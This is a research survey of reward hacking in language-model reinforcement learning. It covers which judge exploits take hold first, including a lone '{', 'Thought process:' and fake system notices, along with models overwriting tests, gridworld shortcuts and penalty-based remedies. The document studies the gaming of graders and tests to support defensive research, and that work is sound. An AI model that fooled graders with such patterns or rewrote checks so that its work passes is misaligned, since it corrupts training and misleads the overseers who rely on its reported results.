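When no program can check an answer, developers often have a second language model compare it with a reference solution. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. Lyu and colleagues took 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often seven judges accepted each one on 471 problems. The strictest judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted "{" on 85% of them but almost none of the other patterns.

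Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which hardly ever wrote these patterns unprompted. They made up 19 of 174,760 answers, which gives a total exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts everything. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three seeds so that every pattern had each share once. The shares did not depend on what the judges accept, so the experiment could separate the effects of the two.

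Training then ran for 300 GRPO steps with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward. For each exploit, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test answers that used it and were wrong but that the judge marked correct. They counted the exploit as established when this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

An exploit became established in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to do so had the highest exposure in all 12. Of the two factors, its acceptance rate was the highest in six runs and its propensity was the highest in two. In five runs, neither factor was the highest.

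Exposure has a smaller lead over the acceptance rate alone when the task is to separate all the exploited patterns from the unexploited ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the acceptance rate scored 0.937. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and it was exploited in all three runs on hard prompts. The model this judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but it accepted "{" on only 13% of problems and was exploited in one of its three runs.

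The 12 runs share three starting models, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs each used a newly fine-tuned model and only two planted exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, one exploit was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Each row of the table covers two runs.

| Exploit established first | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Other planted exploit | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure |
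|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert analysis | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Mention of unnamed theorems | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 |
| "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Mention of unnamed theorems | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 |

The exploit with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The first and third rows used the same judge, but the mention of theorems came first in only one of them because its propensity had changed. The higher exposure was more than twice the lower one in every run, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the two exposures are close.

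### How soon the first exploit takes hold

Across the 12 main runs, the step at which the first exploit became established was roughly

onset ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Doubling the exposure therefore about halves the wait, from step 138 at an exposure of 2 to step 68 at an exposure of 4. By onset, each of these exploits had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to become established, the one rewarded at the highest rate at the start should become established first.

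Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten later runs. The predictions based on exposure had the right exploit in nine of them, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted range. However, the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and onset came earlier than the central estimate in all six runs with two planted exploits.

The wait isn't exactly proportional to 1/exposure, because the rate of reward rises as training reinforces the exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this feedback for training with exact gradients. Let p be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Then

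rate of change of log( h / (1 − h) ) = p (1 − p) × [ leakage + h × D² ]

D measures how far the parameter changes that favour exploits differ from those that favour correct answers. The term with D² is never negative, and for a given D it grows with h, so hacking can speed up its own growth. Leakage is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also pushes the model from correct answers towards exploits. If leakage is sufficiently negative, the share of exploits falls. The reward can't correct this because it depends only on whether the grader accepts an answer.

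A small experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, reported in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), shows a weaker link between rarity and delay. A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
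| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" but took 11 steps instead of 18. If the wait were proportional to 1/exposure, it would have taken under four. The two experiments measure different stages, which may explain the discrepancy. Lyu and colleagues record a rise of five points, while Prime Intellect waits for the word to reach half of the stories. Once the model samples a word regularly, the word's share grows by some factor at each step, so each halving of the starting share adds a roughly constant delay. For a very rare exploit, most of the wait comes before the model samples it regularly. At 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears once in 100,000 answers takes about 390 steps to appear once.

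Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe. "Tuesday" offers limited support for that conclusion. The first three percentages in the table correspond to one, two and three stories out of 640, so the true starting shares could easily be twice or half as high.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In runs with planted exploits, an exploit became established in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, although some exploits in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

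GRPO's scoring explains much of the difference, because it measures each reward as a distance from the group's average in standard deviations. With eight answers, rewards of 0 or 1, and a share q of accepted answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

(1 − q) / √( 8q(1 − q)/7 ) = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

If an exploit is the only accepted answer out of eight, q is 1/8 and its advantage is 2.47. If it is one of six accepted answers, q is 6/8 and its advantage is 0.54, so the exploit changes the model far less even though its reward is the same. In the experiment, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

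Training makes an exploit less likely when the judge rejects it, so the net effect depends on the average over accepted and rejected attempts. Per sampled exploit, this average is roughly (acceptance rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) ).

| Acceptance rate of the exploit | Hard prompts, q = 0.20 | Easy prompts, q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.00 | −0.08 |
| 90% | +1.75 | +0.54 |

An exploit that works 60% of the time increases reward on hard prompts but slightly reduces it on easy ones, where honest answers do better. Multiplying the average gain across prompts by propensity gives a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974). This score also helps to explain the one failed prediction in the ten later runs. The prediction based on exposure was that the model would exploit the fake system notice first. But the judge accepted the notice on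 30% of problems when it was already accepting 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the model had little to gain from using it, and another exploit came first.

The hard and easy problem sets also came from different sources, and nobody has repeated the training using a single source. The formula makes difficulty a convincing explanation, but the experiment alone doesn't prove it.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) reach a similar condition in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough to compute exactly. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the grader accepted one particular wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed. Before training, 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 had the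 same one, the figure rose to 16% on average, though it fell in five of the ten runs.

The shared parameters cause the difference. Each problem where the grader accepts the answer makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and each problem where the grader rejects it makes the model less likely to. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. To a first approximation, a wrong answer becomes more common when the share of problems where the grader accepts it, weighted by how often the model gives it on each, exceeds the model's overall pass rate. This resembles the comparison between an exploit's acceptance rate and q. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation doesn't predict exactly where growth turns into decline. At three times the learning rate, the wrong answer shared by all the problems took over in all ten runs.

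Easy tasks don't always protect against exploits. In another experiment, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" on top of a score for following writing instructions, so the model could earn both. The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 to 77 when it could improve gradually. When all answers in a group get the same task score, that score cancels out, and only the word makes a difference to which answers are favored. With Lyu and colleagues' judges, an exploit earns the same single reward as a correct answer, so frequent correct answers reduce what the model can gain from the exploit.

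Models can also be more likely to try an exploit when a task is harder. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models standard and harder versions of tool-use tasks, with the same exploits available in both. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively, on the harder ones. The benchmark involves no training, so the models already had this tendency. A training run on hard tasks may therefore start with more exploits and also reinforce each one more strongly.

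### Later takeovers and patches

Exposure describes the starting model, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs in the first two rows of the earlier table, the other exploit became established 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Each of these later exploits had an exposure below 1.5 before training, but the judge accepted it more often than the exploit it replaced.

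The group average also explains this. Once "{" fills most of a group, the average reward approaches the 69% rate at which "{" is accepted, so "{" stops becoming more common. "Thought process:" is accepted 86% of the time, which is now above average, so it spreads. The second exploit can spread only if the model still writes it sometimes. In the fourth run, it had disappeared from the model's answers, a narrowing similar to entropy collapse, and the first exploit remained.

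Lyu and colleagues also simulated patches by repeating four runs with one exploit rejected by rule. In two of them, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the exploit that had come first in the original run came first again. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had originally come first. A different exploit took over, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. When there are many planted exploits with similar exposure, blocking one delays onset very little.

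### The same loophole under different training recipes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study when a model starts to hack rather than which exploit it picks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs, using 33 combinations of settings such as prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its code but didn't show it the function. The model could write its own version that always passed. In the remaining runs, the exploitable check used only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their results.

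Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's answers are hacks, a much later stage than a rise of five points. They found that a model's starting rate of hacking does not determine when it reaches onset. A model that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different settings.

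Hacking began earlier when the model sampled more answers per prompt. We would expect this from exposure, since going from 16 to 64 answers per prompt quadruples the number of exploits the model samples at each step. Hacking also began earlier when prompts went from easy to hard than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that this order puts the hard prompts close together, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. That fits the advantage formula, but it's only part of an explanation, because an easy start also postpones the prompts on which hacking is most advantageous.

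They built a simulator to compare settings without a full run for each. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack or neither. At each step it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using effects within and between prompts learned from ten runs of the smaller model. On eight new recipes for the larger model, its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5% on average, because onset varies so much between repeats. One recipe contributed an error of zero to both averages, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

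Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a set they had designed by hand, and trained with them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, so a run that would have reached it at step 100 reached it at about step 197. The standard orders included the easy-first one, so the delay relative to a random order may be smaller. Even with later onset, nearly half of the model's answers can be hacks just before that point.

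The two papers seem to disagree about how much the starting model reveals because they vary different things. Lyu and colleagues keep the training settings fixed and vary the exploits, so differences in exposure decide which exploit wins. Deng and colleagues study one loophole at a time and vary the settings and the model, which changes how many answers the model samples, how much each update changes the model and how often honest answers succeed. Exposure accounts only for the number of answers sampled. It can rank exploits within one planned run, but comparing runs takes more information. Even in Lyu and colleagues' data, relying on exposure alone would have raised false alarms in the runs on easy prompts.

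### Models that hardly ever try the exploit

None of the three control runs without planted exploits showed any exploitation in 300 steps. A fourth run, also without planted exploits but with an easily fooled judge, produced only five exploit answers out of 76,800. This doesn't show that longer training would be safe. At an exposure of 0.03, the fitted formula predicts onset at roughly step 10,000, although that is far outside the range of the data.

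The research group EleutherAI ran into the same problem with larger models. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem contains hints from which a model could work out the exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under many variants of reinforcement learning. They learned faster only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits, which EleutherAI considered too unrealistic to study.

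A fine-tuning experiment suggests that a low propensity to use exploits held models back more than an inability to find them. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

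Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models were smaller and still hacked readily, but the prompts came close to encouraging it. One mentioned a test function the model could supply itself, and the other asked for the most minimalist code that passes the examples shown. How much a model family hacks therefore depends heavily on how close the exploit is to an ordinary answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is consistent with this. When researchers biased a judge towards a certain tone or certain words, models tended to exploit the bias early, while a bias towards self-praise took longer to have an effect.

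Fine-tuning data can accidentally give a model a tendency to hack that it lacked before. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. Several of these models then hacked heavily during reinforcement learning, and one ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. Qwen3 models took longer to start hacking, and Llama 3.1 8B never did. Raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20%, in a fine-tuning set of the same size, made hacking start earlier.

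The fine-tuning examples also appear to have influenced which loophole the models used. The model that reached 96% hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had demonstrated. A model that learned to hack without such examples always changed the puzzle's target number. Both tricks earn the full reward, so the difference presumably comes from what each model tended to write. The two models also differ in size, which may have affected the result.

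MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) deliberately gave their model knowledge of the hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which replicates part of the study, reports that they put hints about the hacks in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before the user's message). MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained the model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking. Their study is best known for finding that models that learn to hack can become misaligned in other ways. It is weaker evidence of how often a model would discover such hacks unaided, because the setup raised the model's propensity to hack before reinforcement learning began.

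Jose and Stastny also used hints, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong. Honest code can't pass such tests, so the model could pass only by hacking. The runs that learned to hack were hacking in nearly 100% of answers within 24 steps. When the model had first read synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

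Apart from this 70-billion-parameter model, the models in these training experiments were mostly small, and in most cases the researchers planted the exploits, hinted at them or built the loophole themselves. Exposure can also be measured only for exploits that someone thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues' audit used 4,000 sampled answers, and a pattern absent from all of them could still have an exposure of up to 0.19. By the fitted formula, an exploit with that exposure would become established at around step 1,600, so a 300-step test run would end without finding it.

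## Can more exploration free a language model from a shortcut?

More exploration can move a language model off a shortcut only if some other behavior gets a higher written reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on small grids, where the models settled on shortcuts, and tried several remedies that did not remove the shortcuts. They blame a failure to explore. The grids' rules are short and public, so we can check this explanation by working out the best policy under the written reward. The explanation is right for the Island Navigation grid, half right for Absent Supervisor and wrong for Boat Race.

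The grids come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite that the AI company DeepMind released. Each grid has a reward that the agent trains on and a separate performance score that the agent never sees. These are the proxy reward and the true reward, which Çağatan and Zhao call the observed and hidden rewards.

Çağatan and Zhao show the model each grid as text. The prompt gives the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal, rules or rewards, so the model can learn what is rewarded only through the training updates. It writes out its reasoning and then picks a move. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with four attempts per group, and cut episodes from the original 100 moves to 50.

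### Boat Race: the shortcut and the laps earn the same

In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a ring of eight cells.

```
#  #  #  #  #
#  A  >  .  #
#  ^  #  v  #
#  .  <  .  #
#  #  #  #  #
```

A marks the start and # marks a wall. The proxy reward subtracts 1 for every move and adds 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. The true reward adds 1 for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for any other move. After training, the 7B and 14B models repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow, earning a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0.

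An agent that sails laps alternately gets +2 for entering an arrow and −1 for entering a corner. An agent that steps onto an arrow and back gets the same rewards in the same order, so no discount factor or finer accounting of individual moves could favour the laps. Leike and colleagues designed the grid this way on purpose and say that both behaviours earn the same amount.

| Behaviour over 50 moves | Proxy reward | True reward |
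|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the grid | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B after training | about 22 | near 0 |

The agent can earn at most 25, because a corner separates each arrow from the next, so it can enter an arrow on at most every other move. A score of 22 is one arrow short of that. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum as about 50, which fits the original 100-move episodes but not their own. The trained models seem to have missed something much better if the maximum is taken to be 50, but they are almost optimal when compared with 25.

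A value of 22 is still slightly below that of the best policy under the written reward. A model can close that gap by stepping on and off the arrow without wasting a move. Çağatan and Zhao write that training never samples the "globally optimal" laps, but laps are better only under the true reward.

They also suggest that GRPO makes the problem worse by scoring whole episodes, so a model that nearly completes a lap gets about the same signal as one that exploits from the start. The signal is the same because both behaviours earn the same reward, and when rewards tie, training probably settles on the behaviour that is easier to carry out. Going back and forth takes two correct decisions, one in the corner and one on the arrow, while a lap takes one in each of eight cells.

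Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, inferred the task from the arrows and completed laps without being shown a reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did not infer the task, and its true reward was −9.1. That rose to 22.0 when Çağatan and Zhao told the model to complete laps. Information about the task therefore helped where the reward could not, but nobody has tested whether either model would keep sailing laps during training on the written reward.

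### Absent Supervisor: exploration would fix half the problem

In Absent Supervisor, the agent walks from A to the goal G, which gives 50 and ends the episode. Each move again costs 1.

```
A  .  .  .
.  #  #  .
P  #  #  .
G  .  .  .
```

The short route takes three moves and crosses P, a punishment tile, while the long route around the walls takes nine. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Stepping on P always reduces the true reward by 30, but it reduces the proxy reward only when the supervisor is present. The long route always earns 41, while the short route earns a proxy reward of 17 with the supervisor present and 47 without. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the same contrast between an apparent 47 and a true 17.

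| Policy | Proxy, supervisor present | Proxy, supervisor absent | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Short route only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |
| Always the long route | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

Two of the three 7B runs reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, while the third stalled. A model that always takes the short route and reaches the goal would score 7 higher on both, so these results are consistent with a model that always takes that route but sometimes fails to reach the goal. This is an exploration failure, since the model loses 24 points in every supervised episode by walking over P. If one of four supervised attempts took the long route and the rest the short one, GRPO would give the long one an advantage of about +1.5, so training would strongly reinforce the long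 route once the model sampled it.

But exploration alone would only get the model to the middle row. With no supervisor, the long route earns 6 less than the short one, so a model that has tried both will learn to take the short one. The true reward would rise from 17 to 29 and stay there. To raise it to 41, the designer has to change the training reward.

The 14B model seems to have gone most of the way to the middle row. When Çağatan and Zhao stopped the run, before it had converged, the model had a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of roughly 25. No route across P has a true value above 17, so the model could average 25 only by taking the long route in at least a third of its episodes. That contradicts their account, in which the model locks into the exploit before it discovers the safer policy. These figures are approximate readings from training curves, but they would have to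 be far off to change the conclusion.

The paper's baseline figures show a large improvement in true performance on this grid, despite the statement in its summary that reinforcement learning fails to improve true performance and can degrade it. The untrained 7B and 14B models had true rewards of −56 and −62.5, mostly because they failed to reach the goal. Training taught them to reach it but also opened a gap of about 15 points between the proxy and the true reward, which matches the size of the missing punishment when a model crosses P in every unsupervised episode.

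### Island Navigation: a real failure to explore

In Island Navigation, a robot starts four moves from a goal worth 50 and three moves from the nearest water. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao read the models' attempts and found that the models mistook water tiles for the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the episode.

A direct walk to the goal earns 46, a direct walk into the water earns −3, and wandering for all 50 moves earns −50. If one attempt in a group drowns and the other three wander, GRPO reinforces drowning. Once all four attempts drown equally fast, their rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from. The written reward for walking directly to the goal is 49 points higher than for walking directly into the water, so this is an exploration failure by any version of the test.

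Both papers describe Island Navigation as a grid where the proxy reward and the true reward coincide. But the released code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, subtracts 50 from only the true reward when the agent enters the water. The untrained models' scores confirm that the proxy omits this penalty, because they averaged between −2.1 and −7.6, which would be impossible with a penalty of 50.

Leaving the penalty out of the proxy creates the trap, though it doesn't change which behaviour is best. With the penalty included, drowning would earn −53, slightly less than wandering, so the proxy would not steer training towards it. Jueng's +5 pit is the same kind of trap.

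A fourth grid, Distributional Shift, supports this explanation. It has lava in place of water, and its proxy reward does subtract 50 for entering the lava. The untrained 1.5B and 14B models scored exactly −52, the value of walking straight into the lava two moves away. Reaching the goal takes eight moves, twice as many as on the island, yet models of all four sizes learned to do it. Their initial tendency to walk into the hazard was just as strong as on the island, but training removed it when the proxy reward penalized the hazard. The grids also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

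Using a larger model may help on the island. One of the three 14B runs found the goal and scored about 45. Çağatan and Zhao sensibly treat this as an occasional escape, because the result didn't hold across seeds.

### What a random explorer learned on the same grids

Leike and colleagues had already trained conventional agents on these grids, which gives a rough test of what wide exploration can do. One was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. On each of the three grids, it started with entirely random moves and lowered ε to 0.01 over 900,000 of its million training steps.

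| Grid | Language models | Rainbow | Best policy under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Back and forth (7B and 14B) | Back and forth | Laps or back-and-forth, tied |
| Absent Supervisor | Short route, apparently with or without the supervisor (7B) | Short route when unsupervised | Short route only when unsupervised |
| Island Navigation | Into the water (1.5B to 7B) | To the goal | To the goal |

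Rainbow came close to the best policy under the proxy each time, whether or not the designer wanted that policy. On the island, a walker that picks its moves at random goes directly to the goal at least once in 64 episodes, so Rainbow was bound to find the direct route early. Rainbow also stepped into the water more than 100 times along the way, which would be a real problem with a physical robot.

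Lack of coverage can't explain Rainbow's failure in Boat Race. On a ring of eight cells, a random walker completes a clockwise lap in about a quarter of 100-move episodes, so the agent must have sampled laps many times in early training. It dropped them or never preferred them because they earned no extra reward.

Rainbow's result also counts against Çağatan and Zhao's explanation of the language models' behavior. They argue that the models' initial competence, the ability to read the grid and head for the nearest reward, stops them from exploring alternatives. That may well be true on the island, where the models appear to misread the water. But Rainbow began Boat Race with no competence and learned the same shortcut. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that small PPO agents, with fewer than 16,000 parameters, learn it too.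 To get well-behaved agents, the researchers had to train them on the true reward.

Rainbow is only loosely comparable to the language models. The agents differ in almost every respect, and Leike and colleagues tuned theirs considerably and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Still, the Rainbow results are the only evidence here from an agent that certainly explored each grid widely.

### The attempted remedies

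Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training, besides using larger models.

| Change | Grids with reported results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for single moves instead of whole episodes | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | Same behaviour |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
| The same prompt with 10 past steps shown instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | Same shortcut |
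| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.01 | All four | Same shortcuts; Distributional Shift still solved |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.1 | Not broken down by grid | Incoherent text, erratic and very low rewards |

The first change replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that also compares different moves made from the same state in different attempts. GiGPO failed on the island because, as the paper explains, there is no good move to compare with the bad ones if no attempt reaches the goal.

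The exploration prompt asked the model to think about which parts of the grid it had not visited and whether the obvious move was the best one. Models given this prompt explored more at the start of training, but they still converged on the short route in Absent Supervisor once they found it. We should partly expect this from any good learner, since the short route is the better choice in half of the episodes on that grid. The prompt had more room to help on the island, where the reward clearly favours the goal, but Çağatan and Zhao report no results for it there. Their conclusion that prompting can't break the shortcuts therefore rests on a grid where the reward partly supports the shortcut.

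They hoped a longer history would let the model detect when it was repeating itself. The history lists past grids and moves but not rewards, so a model can use it to detect that it always takes the same route, but not that another route would give a higher reward.

A language model's exploration depends partly on which approaches it chooses to try, so a prompt can change how it explores. Researchers are also studying whether models could alter their own exploration to influence what they learn in training.

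The entropy results fit earlier evidence that entropy bonuses are fragile over large vocabularies and long answers. The model can write up to 2,048 tokens before each move, and the move itself is a single word, so a bonus that spreads probability over tokens mostly affects the wording of the reasoning. Even when the bonus changes a move, the model has to keep to the new direction for nine moves to complete the long route. Çağatan and Zhao similarly say that the task needs sustained commitment to a different path. They tried only two coefficients, a factor of ten apart, so a value in between might still help on Absent Supervisor and the island, but no coefficient could give the model a reason to prefer laps in Boat Race.

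The experiments also used groups of four attempts throughout. If a model takes the long route in one supervised episode out of 1,000, larger groups would sample it sooner. The paper doesn't report how often training sampled that route.

### A case where a push to explore seems to have worked

*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success on a different task. A language model rewrites a search query, a search system retrieves documents for the new query, and the reward is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results rank the relevant documents. The models tended to copy the query unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's rewrites scored 0.637, so rewriting initially lowered the reward on average.

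They call copying the query unchanged reward hacking. It better fits the definition of an exploration failure, because some rewrites earn more than the copy under the same reward. It is also doubtful that copying is reward hacking, since a query that retrieves the right documents serves the user well whether or not a model has changed it.

To get the model to explore, they made two changes. An earlier method had told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one, and they replaced that instruction with one that encourages the model to try different strategies. They also subtracted a fixed penalty p from the reward for an exact copy:

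r_final = r − p if the rewritten query equals the original, and r otherwise

They then tested the changes in turn on HotpotQA.

| Training setup | Share of queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that says to keep the query if nothing is better | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| The same prompt, plus the penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement, and it did not change the reward. The score fell by 0.002 when the penalty was added to the reward, though this may be noise. Wang and colleagues present the penalty as critical, but their figures suggest that it mainly stopped the model from copying queries that were already good, and they concede that it may slightly hurt performance in those cases. They also give the penalty's size as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another.

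The size of the penalty may matter little, because GRPO can magnify a tiny penalty just as it magnifies a tiny novelty bonus. If the copied and rewritten queries in a group retrieve equally good results, the model learns to rewrite the query even though this doesn't improve the search.

It is less clear that exploration during training caused the gain from the prompt. If the model had the same prompt in training and testing, the instruction could have improved the final rewrites directly. Training a model with the exploratory prompt and testing it with the conservative one would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues also did not combine the penalty with the conservative prompt, so a penalty might still help a model that nothing else pushes to explore.

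The query-rewriting model also started in a much easier position than the models on the island. Even with the conservative prompt, it changed half of the queries, so training could compare many rewrites with the copies, and each rewrite was scored immediately. The models on the island had to make four correct moves towards a goal they had mistaken for something else.

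## How can exploration be managed when the reward may be wrong?

Designers often don't know whether more exploration will lead an agent to better behaviour or to an exploit. They can keep the agent close to a policy they trust, make it avoid whatever is uncertain, search for reward errors and correct them before final training, or penalise particular behaviours. All of these change which states the agent visits, so they can also keep it away from good behaviour.

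### Staying near a trusted policy

The usual method penalises the *KL divergence* between the trained policy π and a trusted policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

maximise J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

J is the expected proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. The trusted policy is the language model before RLHF.

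For a single choice, the best policy under the penalised objective is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β )

This penalises a rare good behaviour exactly as much as an equally rare exploit. The earlier example with three behaviours shows what that can cost. Take as the trusted policy the agent at ε = 0.2 that follows the near shortcut. It completes the intended route once in 160,000 episodes and the remote exploit once in 26 billion. If we treat each episode as a single choice, the formula gives these results:

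| β | Near shortcut | Intended route | Remote exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.035 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 8% | 32% | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| 0.025 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −0.95 |

No value of β makes the intended route the usual behaviour. Switching to it adds 0.3 reward for a divergence of about 12, while switching to the exploit adds 0.7 for a divergence of about 24, which is more reward per unit of divergence. If the exploit's reward were less than 0.9, some values of β would make the intended route the usual behaviour. In the earlier calculation, an agent with no penalty did far better in a million episodes at ε = 0.2.

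### Penalising the states an agent visits

A small change in action probabilities can greatly change where an agent ends up. Suppose a valve opens only if the agent turns two keys in succession. The trusted policy turns each key with probability 0.1%, and the trained policy with probability 2%. Each probability rises by less than two percentage points, but the valve opens 400 times as often, once in 2,500 episodes instead of once in a million.

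Repeated chances to take a harmful action have a similar effect. If a single action moves the agent permanently into a harmful state, raising the probability of that action from 0.1% to 2% per move raises the share of 100-move episodes that end in that state from about 10% to 87%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe such a case in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. At each moment the trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the trusted policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

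Their alternative compares the state-visitation distributions of the two policies, d for the trained policy and d₀ for the trusted one:

maximise J(π) − λ √χ², where χ² = Σ d(s, a)² / d₀(s, a) − 1

Each state-action pair adds the fraction of time the agent spends on it, multiplied by how many times as often the trained policy visits it as before. If the agent visits a pair 400 times as often, the multiplier is 400. In a KL divergence, the multiplier would be the logarithm of 400, or about 6.

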